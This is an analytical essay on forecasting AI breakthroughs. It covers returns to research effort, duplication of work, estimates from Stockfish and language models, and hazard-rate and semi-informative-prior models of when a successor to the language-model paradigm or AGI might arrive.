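With a T0 of 30 years and a λ of 0.75, the wait is 15.7 years if g is 0.10. At that rate, effort doubles about every seven years, which is close to the growth in the number of AI publications between 2013 and 2023. If g is 0.69, effort doubles every year, which is slower than the recent growth at a leading laboratory, and the wait is 5.4 years. In this faster case, more than 40% of the work happens in the final year.

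Fast growth also makes the date less sensitive to how hard the problem is. If the discovery needed ten times as much work, so that T0 was 300 years, the wait would rise from 15.7 to 42 years with slow growth, but only from 5.4 to 9.8 years with fast growth. A forecaster who badly misjudges the difficulty can still get the date nearly right, as long as effort keeps doubling every year.

A sudden increase in effort, however, saves less time in a field that is already growing fast. If effort doubles every year, it will rise tenfold within 3.3 years anyway, so a tenfold increase today can bring the discovery forward by at most 3.3 years. In the example, such an increase cuts the wait from 5.4 to 2.6 years in the fast-growing field and from 15.7 to 4.5 years in the slowly growing one.

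### A series of breakthroughs

These waits are for one discovery, and to compare a successor with earlier breakthroughs, we also need to account for each being harder than the last. Suppose each breakthrough needs D times as much effective effort as the one before, where effective effort is E^λ summed over the years. If every breakthrough multiplies A by the same factor m, the formula gives D = m^β.

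When effort grows at a steady rate, the intervals between breakthroughs settle at

interval = ln D / (λ × g)

because after that many years the field does D times as much useful work as it did before. With a D of 10 and a λ of 0.75, breakthroughs come about every 31 years if g is 0.10, and every 4.4 years if g is 0.69. The level of effort does not appear in this formula at all. Two fields that grow equally fast end up with the same interval, even if one is a hundred times larger.

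The lasting pace of breakthroughs therefore depends on how fast effort grows. A permanent tenfold increase on top of that growth eventually brings each breakthrough forward by the same amount, about 3.3 years if effort already doubles annually, but doesn't shorten the time between them. Jones's 2022 review includes a formula for how fast the initial speedup fades. With Jones's β of 0.2 for chips, doubling the industry's research effort would at first double the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but half of the extra speed would be gone in about six years.

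The intervals between breakthroughs lengthen quickly if a field stops growing. If the field with an interval of 4.4 years stopped growing just after a breakthrough, the next one would take 17 years and the one after that 174. In the slower field, the next one would take 120 years. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

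No field can outgrow the rest of the economy forever. Jones attributes only about 20% of US economic growth per person since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to rising education, better use of talent and a growing share of people doing research. None of these trends can continue indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. If growth in AI research slowed to 5% a year, the interval in the example would be about 60 years. The paper predicts that AI labour, which is growing much faster, will lift this limit.

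D is a guess in all these examples. A D of 10 is similar to the increase in research needed for each doubling of US productivity. But if a new paradigm gave researchers better tools for finding the next one, D could be close to 1 or even below it. At a D of 1, breakthroughs would keep coming sooner as long as effort grew, as people with the first of the two intuitions about effort hope.

### Why researchers step on each other's toes

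The value of λ matters most when effort rises suddenly. Economists call the loss from working in parallel the "stepping on toes" effect. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, describe two forms. Two researchers may make the same improvement to inkjet printing without knowing about each other, or companies may knowingly race to develop a faster chip because the winner gets the patent. AI laboratories risk accidental duplication when they keep their methods secret, and they duplicate work knowingly when they compete to release the same feature.

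A simple example shows how duplication can grow with the size of a field. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random to test. With 100 researchers, about 63 of the ideas get tested. With 200, about 87 do, so doubling the number of researchers raises the number of ideas tested by 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. Doubling again to 400 would bring the total to about 98. λ would be higher if researchers coordinated their choices or had more ideas to choose from, so it depends partly on how they organise themselves.

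Some work also has to happen in order, as Forethought points out. If the result of one experiment determines which one to run next, adding people to the second doesn't help until the first has finished. A field that grows quickly may also have to hire less able researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly correct for this by measuring effort by spending, since less able researchers usually earn less.

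"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports no consensus on the value of λ. It mostly assumes a value of 1 and checks the results with 0.75, which lowers the estimated yearly fall in research productivity for chips from 6.8% to 5.1%. It also mentions an economist who considered values above 1, since a larger community might help its members think of more ideas.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates in a meta-regression, which also tests which features of the studies explain their different results. The average estimate was about 0.2. At that value, ten times the effort shortens the wait by a factor of only 1.6, and halving the wait takes 32 times the effort. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research effort by the number of workers or accounted for links between countries, and lower in studies of rich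 countries alone.

We should be cautious about applying 0.2 to AI. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias: journals may have favoured certain results. Estimates were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for separating causation from correlation, so studies without them may understate λ. And comparing whole economies is quite different from studying the search for one idea in one field.

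Rapid growth in research effort may also make λ lower in AI than in an industry like chips. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication is worse when a field tries to double its research within a year than when it grows gradually, because people then have time to spread out. The leading AI laboratories have been more than doubling their effort every year, while research effort in chips took about ten years to double.

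Past trends can't determine λ and β separately, because a long period of steady growth reveals only their ratio, r. Chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort, so r is about 5. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits that, and so does a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.15. Both pairs lead to the same forecast if effort keeps growing at the same rate, but to different forecasts if effort suddenly rises tenfold.

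The table repeats the earlier calculations for four values of λ, including the average from the meta-regression. The first three rows show the wait for a discovery that would take 30 years at today's effort. The last two show the intervals between breakthroughs in a series where each needs ten times the effective effort of the one before.

| Illustration, in years | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 |
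|---|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery, effort rises tenfold now and then stays constant | 3.0 | 5.3 | 12 | 19 |
| One discovery, effort doubles every seven years | 14 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
| One discovery, effort doubles every year | 4.5 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12 |
| Series, effort doubles every seven years | 23 | 31 | 58 | 115 |
| Series, effort doubles every year | 3.3 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 17 |

For a single discovery, λ matters less when effort keeps growing than when it rises once. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.2 makes the wait more than six times as long after a one-off tenfold increase in effort, but less than three times as long when effort doubles every year. Even with the heavy duplication found in the meta-regression, annual doubling would cut a 30-year wait to 12 years. But the doubling would have to continue for all 12 years, and by the end the field would be using about 4,000 times as much effort as it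 does today.

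## What returns to research effort have been measured in AI?

Most estimates of the return to research (r) for AI software lie between about 0.8 and 4. Several of the best known are close to 1, which means that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. But the time that extra effort saves depends mainly on λ, which almost none of these studies can measure.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

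The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. The ratio equals r when progress is steady, because extra effort then exactly offsets extra difficulty.

The ratio is a misleading estimate of r when progress isn't steady. It is too high when progress is slowing, because rising difficulty outweighs the growth in research effort, and too low when progress is speeding up. A young field that is still using up its easy improvements can therefore seem to have much better returns than it will have later.

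### A chess program and four single figures

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made the first systematic estimates of r for software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers publish its playing strength and a record of the tests they run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency by working out how much extra computing time an older version would have needed to improve by the same amount. A gain of about 99 rating points counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day.

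Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole formula to 255 observations and estimated a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. At these values, growing effort added about 9% a year to the rate of progress (0.39 × 23%), while growing difficulty took away about 26% (0.48 × 55%). The simple ratio overstated r almost threefold because Stockfish's progress was far from steady.

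The table compares this result with their other estimates. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as a delivery schedule, under fixed limits.

| Field | Measure of effort | Simple ratio | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | tests run | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
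| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| US economy | research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |

The ranges for the four middle rows are 90% intervals. For each row, Erdil and colleagues started from a very broad guess centred on 1 and updated it with a single figure for the average growth of efficiency. The r for SAT solvers, the highest in the table, is one of the least reliable because its growth figure was indirect. They took another paper's conclusion that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

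Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy was about 0.32, close to the 0.25 in the table. But research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data amount to only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity. They could rule it out for Stockfish, because the number of tests did not follow efficiency so closely.

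Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises this work for a wider audience, gives the most weight to the chess program Stockfish because its data are the best. That seems right, though a single chess program provides limited evidence about research on general learning methods.

### Estimates for language models

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) built on these figures and put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. For comparison, it estimated an r of 4 for algorithms in general, since the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Forethought also argued that the usual estimates leave out improvements made after training and abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether.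 It thought each omission might make the estimates too low by as much as a factor of two.

Those adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. Forethought then made another, lowering its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the amount of computing hardware stopped growing, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the simple ratio for language models. They took their efficiency figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on 230 models and found that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. They assumed that staff and chips were also roughly tripling each year, so the ratio is ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1. The same calculation for OpenAI alone after 2022, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its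 staff about 2.3-fold, also gives roughly 1.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because both calculations use the same threefold growth in efficiency. That figure describes models released between 2012 and 2023, while the figures for effort come mostly from the years since 2022. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, as counts of papers suggest, r was higher than 1.

Newer estimates of efficiency growth are also higher. In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once improvements after pretraining are included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The table gives the simple ratio for different combinations of growth in efficiency and effort.

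| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort grows 2.5-fold | Effort grows 3-fold | Effort grows 3.5-fold | Effort grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 50-fold | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort threefold, r is about 2. The last column allows for AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left the agents out of their estimate because they thought agents were still a small part of total research costs. If AI labour has raised the growth of effort to tenfold a year, even Ho's faster progress is consistent with an r of 1.

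### What counts as effort

The result depends even more on whose research effort is counted. If effort grew only as fast as submissions to NeurIPS, about 27% a year since 2017, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would give an r of 4.6. Measuring effort by the worldwide count of AI publications, which grew even more slowly, would give an r above 12.

It is unclear whether to measure research effort across the whole field or only at the leading laboratories. Counting only laboratory staff leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas the laboratories use, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past a layer and came from work on image recognition. But a count of everyone who has written an AI paper includes many whose work has nothing to do with language models. Erdil and colleagues note that when a field is new, a narrow measure usually grows much faster than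 a broad one because it starts from almost nothing.

Headcounts also leave out computing power. Researchers have had more chips for experiments each year, so counting only people attributes to them some of the progress that the extra chips made possible. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by including experimental compute in effort, but their estimate doesn't show how well more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Laboratories have also been training larger models, and some improvements in method save more compute when the model is larger. None of the estimates above separates this effect of model size from the discovery of new methods.

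Progress could also drive effort, because people and money move towards fields that are already progressing quickly, as when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT. Effort and progress would then rise together even if the extra effort achieved little. Erdil and colleagues point out that this could bias estimates of returns in either direction, depending on how people respond to a promising field. To remove the bias, they would have needed something that changed the amount of research without otherwise affecting progress, and they could not find it, even for Stockfish.

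### What counts as progress

Estimates of efficiency are uncertain partly because companies publish little about how they train their models. One method compares the training compute of models with similar ability, but it can produce absurd results. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year.

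The best laboratories tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a statistical model that assumes everyone has equally good methods at any given time can fail to separate the two effects. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated rate of progress to as little as a ninth of Ho's earlier figure.

Most of these studies also count better data as better algorithms. Ho compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient between the two, yet their architectures are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data explain much of the gain. Developers now filter their training text, pay people to write examples, and train small models on the outputs of large ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this last way, kept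 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model, which DistilBERT depended on, so the method did not reduce the total compute to 3%.

Good data can make current training methods much more efficient without bringing a new way of learning any closer. Measured efficiency could therefore keep improving for years even if researchers made no progress toward the next paradigm.

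### Why r cannot date a discovery

Even if we measured r perfectly, we could not work out from it how much time extra effort saves, because r is 1 whether λ and β are both 0.4 or both 1. The next table compares these two cases, assuming for ease of comparison that a discovery becomes possible once efficiency has risen 100-fold. Efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1 in both columns.

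| What happens to effort from today | Wait if λ and β are 1 | Wait if λ and β are 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps tripling every year | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| It rises tenfold at once, then keeps tripling | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| It stops growing | 90 years | 12 years |
| It rises tenfold at once, then stops growing | 9 years | 4.8 years |

As long as effort keeps tripling, r is enough to predict the date. But if effort stops growing, the forecast with λ and β both at 1 is 78 years apart from the forecast with both at 0.4, although both pairs of values fit the same history. When both are 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, so recent progress has depended almost entirely on effort growing every year. When both are 0.4, each doubling takes only about a third more work than the last, so a field of constant size can still make substantial progress.

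Stockfish is the only software case with enough data to estimate λ separately. The estimate is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so running ten times as many tests would shorten the wait for a given improvement by a factor of about 2.5. This is higher than the average of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found across economic studies, and well below the value of 1 that Bloom and colleagues mostly assume. Estimates of λ for the other software fields are too imprecise to be of much use. In computer vision, the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so ten times the effort could shorten the wait by a factor of anywhere from two to a million.

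Even Stockfish's λ may not apply to a new paradigm. Most of the tests used to estimate it checked small changes to an existing program, and developers can work on many such changes at the same time. The largest jump in the data came in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues had to use a statistical model that allows sudden jumps, and jumps like this one were rare even in simulations of that model.

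### How much came from the Transformer

The measurements for language models cover one change that was closer to a new paradigm. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The Transformer, which replaced them, changed the architecture but kept the basic way of learning, which is to predict the next token.

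*Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the Transformer with a sevenfold gain in efficiency, equal to nearly two years of ordinary improvement. That was about 20% of all the progress since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. On this account, even the field's most famous architecture was just one large step in fairly steady progress. But the paper warns that the figure could be too low if the Transformer made it easier to use more compute productively.

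In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility experimentally. They first replaced the improvements in a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7-fold, but the full set of changes, including the move from LSTMs, reduced compute only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

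They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly errors fell as training compute rose. Part of a language model's error is unavoidable because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. With ten times the compute, the rest of the error fell by about 19% in Transformers and 14% in LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Reversing most of the Transformer's later improvements hardly changed how quickly its errors fell.

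Extending these lines to the much larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose about 3,360-fold after 2012:

| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 scale | Share of progress (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

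The Transformer's share is thus more than three times as large as in the earlier study. The total is smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, at about 2.1-fold a year instead of nearly threefold. With effort tripling each year, r would be about 0.7. At the smallest scales, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in the whole decade, less than computer hardware did.

These figures are extrapolated a long way from small experiments, which took three days on eight graphics chips that were already several years old. The training runs of 2023 used more than ten thousand times as much compute as the largest experiment. If the difference between the two slopes is wrong by 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, and one method of calculation gives a much wider range. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so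 a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But the move to Transformers and the better balance of data account for most of the measured progress in all of these variations.

When an efficiency gain grows with scale, r is hard to interpret because it depends on which design is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains larger and larger versions of one unchanged modern design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, its advantage would stay at twofold. If research effort were tripling every year, the same models would give an r of 0.44 with the first comparison and zero with the second.

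Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual measure of efficiency is wrong for this reason, but suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies were building large models. If compute had been fixed, researchers might have looked for methods that work well at small scale, and found more of them. Past estimates would then understate what researchers could achieve without more chips.

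If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, most of a decade's measured progress came from one architecture, the Transformer, which a small team published in 2017, and from companies spending more to train it. The smooth growth in efficiency would then be weak evidence of how regularly such architectures arrive. A larger field could have improved the LSTM faster for years without finding the Transformer any sooner.

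## Does a rare breakthrough obey the same law as steady improvement?

The waits calculated from the Jones formula are based on the assumption that a discovery takes a fixed amount of work, which a field finishes on a definite date. But a successor to the language model could arrive early or late by luck. Its hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it arrives, given that it has not arrived yet.

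If the hazard rate stays at h, the chance that the discovery arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−h × t), and the average wait is 1/h. At 10% a year, the average wait is ten years, but the discovery has a 39% chance of arriving within five years and a 37% chance of taking more than ten. After ten years without success, the average remaining wait is still ten years, because the hazard rate hasn't changed.

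Extra effort shortens the wait by raising the hazard rate, h. If h is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, a one-off rise in effort shortens the average wait by the same factor as it would if the discovery took a fixed amount of work. Luck affects how widely the possible dates spread. Suppose a discovery would take 30 years on average at today's effort, and λ is 0.75. If effort stays constant, the wait has a 90% chance of being between 1.5 and 90 years. If effort doubles every year, that range narrows to between 1.1 and 7.4 years, because h soon rises so high that even with bad luck the wait is short.

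### Three accounts of where breakthroughs come from

Economists disagree about whether adding researchers raises the rate of breakthroughs permanently or only for a while. In Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), innovations arrive at random, and in the simplest version their average rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Each innovation raises productivity by the same percentage and is as easy to find as the one before. In this model, having ten times as many researchers therefore makes breakthroughs permanently ten times as frequent.

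Their model also explains why companies might not make that effort. An innovator earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation replaces its product, so a company that expects rivals to do a lot of research soon has less reason to pay for research now. An AI company might likewise spend less on research if it expected others to copy or surpass a new architecture within a year.

Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) tries to explain why the number of patents stayed fairly level while research effort grew many times over. In its model, each idea is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques, and it counts as an invention only if it beats the best one so far. After K draws, the next draw is equally likely to take any of K + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1/(K + 1). That chance is 1 in 11 after ten draws and 1 in 1,001 after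 a thousand. A field of constant size therefore produces inventions less and less often, while a field that grows by a steady percentage produces them at a steady rate.

Suppose a field has searched for 50 years with constant effort. It would need another 50 years for an even chance of a new record, but only five with ten times the effort. The advantage then fades, because the larger field also accumulates draws ten times as fast, and each new draw is less likely to set a record than the one before. A permanent tenfold increase in effort would only ever bring about 2.3 extra records on average (the natural logarithm of 10).

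In this model, small improvements and breakthroughs come from the same draws, and the distribution of idea quality determines how rare the breakthroughs are. Suppose that quality follows a power law. The share of records at least ten times as good as their predecessor is then one in ten if the exponent is 1 and one in a hundred if it is 2. If effort doubles every year, records come about every 1.4 years with either exponent, but tenfold records come about every 14 years with an exponent of 1 and every 144 years with an exponent of 2.

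The Transformer could have come from such a pool. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, its advantage over the older design was between about 8-fold and 29-fold. With an exponent of 1, between one record in 8 and one in 29 is that large. But they estimate that the advantage at the scale of 2023 was 352-fold, which would be a very unusual draw. Whether an invention looks like an ordinary large improvement can therefore depend on when someone measures it.

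Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) offers a more optimistic model of the supply of ideas, in which researchers make new ideas by combining pairs of old ones. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950, and 1,000 can form almost half a million. The number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone can test, so progress depends on the resources available to develop them. With ten times the effort, researchers develop ten times as many, and each success can be used in later combinations.

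But researchers can't test a combination until they have all its parts. In the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a post about technology forecasting, readers argued over one of Weitzman's examples, Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. One reader thought every material had about the same small chance of working. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, and carbonised cotton thread would have worked just as well if he had tried it first. Another replied that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making an electric light, and that Edison's bulb went into mass production nearly 100 years after the first research prototype.

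Both readers have a point, but about different periods. Ten times as many assistants could have saved Edison most of the time he spent searching, but the same number of extra people in 1700 would first have had to discover a great deal about electricity.

| Model | Effect of ten times the effort at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Howitt | Breakthroughs come ten times as often | They keep coming ten times as often |
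| Kortum | New records come ten times as often | The extra speed fades after about 2.3 extra records |
| Weitzman, all ingredients available | Researchers test combinations ten times as fast | The speed lasts and can increase |
| Weitzman, an ingredient missing | Little changes | The wait shortens only if the extra effort also finds the ingredient |

Weitzman's model seems closest to how the Transformer came about, since attention and residual connections both existed before 2017. Nobody knows whether the components of the Transformer's successor have already been published, but if they have, today's much larger field should find the right combination considerably sooner than the field of 2012 would have.

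### Estimating a hazard rate that nobody has observed

None of these models gives the hazard rate for a discovery that has never happened. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson developed a way to estimate one for AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has heard only how much effort the field was using and that it had not yet succeeded. He then asked what chance that person should give to AGI by 2036.

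The calculation uses Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely before any evidence. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But it also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years, which is implausibly high for such an ambitious project.

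Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, chosen by looking at other projects. A second setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n), so the chance that it fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for m trials in a row cancels almost every term, which leaves

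chance of success within m trials = 1 − (n + N − 1)/(n + N + m − 1)

Davidson's central value for N was 300. The years from 1956 to 2020 count as 64 failures, and the years to 2036 count as 16 more trials. The chance of a success by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

The failures hardly matter, since 64 of them lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The choice of N matters far more, as an N of 100 gives 8.9% and an N of 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson based the choice on four kinds of comparison and called all of them fairly weak. One was a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Another was the record of notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. The conjecture record is the best documented of the four, but it dates from before AI systems could prove well-known conjectures,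 so the rate may no longer hold.

### Counting effort instead of years

If each calendar year counts as one trial, research effort can't affect the date, because a year with a million researchers counts the same as a year with ten. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years the field has worked. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage, each year contains the same number of these trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

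Davidson set the first-trial probability for this version by assuming that a typical field grows 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. If AI had grown at that rate, the new definition would give the same answer as counting calendar years. But AI papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, so the total rose about 2.5 times as fast as in a typical field. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 160 years in a typical field, and the 16 years ahead count as 40. The formula gives 1 − 459/499, or 8%, about double the earlier figure. The increase is less than 2.5-fold because the past failures also count for more.

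In the third version, a trial is a 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run so far. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall 100-fold between 2020 and 2036, and spending on the largest run to rise from about $4.6 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. With N still at 300 and one doubling of total research counted as equal to five doublings of compute, the result is about 10%.

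Davidson's central figure for compute is higher, at 15%, because it averages that result with three estimates based on biology. One of these gives even odds of AGI once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. The other two count failures only from the point when training runs became large enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, which excludes nearly all the failures since 1956. So the rise from 10% to 15% comes from assumptions about brains and about when to start counting, not from growth in compute alone.

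### Percentages or absolute amounts

Davidson could have counted each researcher-year as a trial, instead of each 1% rise in total researcher-years. The two definitions lead to very different forecasts when a field is growing quickly. If the total grows 11% a year, it increases 5.3-fold in 16 years, so more than four-fifths of all the work up to 2036 would come after 2020.

With absolute trials, the forecast depends almost entirely on how much work people originally expected AGI to need. If they gave even odds of success by the time the field had done as much work as it had by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 68%. If they thought even odds would take ten times that much work, the chance would be 28%, and if a thousand times, 0.4%. Davidson rejected absolute trials partly because nobody knew even roughly how much effort AGI would take, and because the definition concentrates most of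 the chance in a short period. The definition also implies, oddly, that if effort kept growing exponentially for a thousand years without success, the chance for the following year would be as high as ever.

Percentage trials imply instead that each doubling of the total has about the same chance of success as the last. This is close to Kortum's model, and the formulas are identical if K equals N + n − 1, but the reasons differ. In Kortum's model, a new idea has to beat more and more earlier ones, while in Davidson's, repeated failure is evidence that the problem was hard all along. Absolute trials are closer to Aghion and Howitt's model, in which every year of a researcher's work has the same chance of success.

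The definition of a trial greatly affects the value of extra effort. Suppose the number of AI researchers had jumped tenfold at the end of 2020 and then kept growing at 11% a year. With percentage trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have only doubled, from 8% to about 16%, even though this version assumes no loss from duplicated work within a year.

### The assumptions against what happened

Research inputs have mostly grown faster than Davidson assumed. Submissions to NeurIPS have risen by about 27% a year since 2017, although the number of AI publications worldwide grew by only about 9% a year between 2013 and 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Davidson's low assumption was that the largest training runs would reach that level in 2036, about 13 years later. His overall estimate used a middle value of $1 billion.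 OpenAI's entire computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, so a $1 billion training run is no longer a distant prospect, though a $100 billion run still is.

Correcting the growth rate for researchers would change the result less than we might expect. Davidson calculated that growth of 21% a year instead of 11% would raise the central figure from 8% to 11%. The passage of time without AGI lowers the estimate. The average across all three definitions was also 8%, and Davidson found that it would fall to 4.6% for someone who could rule out AGI arriving before the end of 2025, because fewer trials would then remain before 2036. But the method deliberately leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, so none of these figures is a sensible forecast today.

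The method is still useful for a successor paradigm, given new inputs. Suppose we count from 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and set N at 20, which means even odds of a replacement within 19 years. Nine years have passed without one, so the chance in the next ten is 1 − 28/38, or 26%. If each of these years counts as five ordinary ones because the field is growing so fast, n becomes 45 and m becomes 50, and the chance is 44%. The N of 20 is only an illustration, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. A fivefold increase in the number of trials per year raises the chance by much less than fivefold.

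### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

The reader who brought up the ancient Greeks thought the whole method worthless. This reader argued that the earliest attempts at any particular invention had practically no chance of success, and that the chance rose sharply only once the necessary knowledge was in place. On this view, a "first trial" is not a clear event with a sensible probability, and it has little to do with the chances of later trials.

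Davidson had already answered much of this in the report. The first-trial probability expresses how hard the problem looked at the outset, and the length of a trial is arbitrary. A forecaster could start from a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years and work out the matching probability for a year or a month. Shortening the trials increases their number but lowers each one's chance of success, so the forecast stays the same. Anyone who thinks the first ten years were hopeless can start counting in 1966. Davidson admits that this is only a partial fix, because the real chance would rise gradually instead of jumping in one year.

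A better answer is to divide the goal into several parts, each with its own unknown difficulty. The chance of finishing is then very low in the early years and higher later. Davidson kept the chance of AGI within 100 years at about 25% and found that the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. In a version with ten steps that researchers had to finish in order, the yearly chance after about 50 years was within a factor of two of the original.

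These results are reassuring only if we have no idea how many parts remain. If we knew that several independent parts were missing, the forecast would be much lower. Under Laplace's original rule, the chance by 2036 is 20% with one part missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The objection is therefore stronger when forecasting a successor than it is for Davidson's isolated forecaster, because people who work on new architectures have opinions about what is missing. A hazard rate is reasonable when we know little about the steps, but we should replace it when we know more.

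### Searching in parallel

Some steps take time however many people work on them. A team has to build a prototype, wait for the results, correct its mistakes and then repeat the test at a larger scale. Suppose a discovery needs two years of such work in sequence, plus 200 team-years of searching that different teams can share out. The time it takes is

wait = 2 + 200 / number of directions searched at once

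If every team explores a different direction, ten teams need 22 years and a thousand teams need 2.2 years. If the thousand teams explore only 50 directions, with 20 teams doing the same work in each, they need six years.

| Teams | Directions | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4 |

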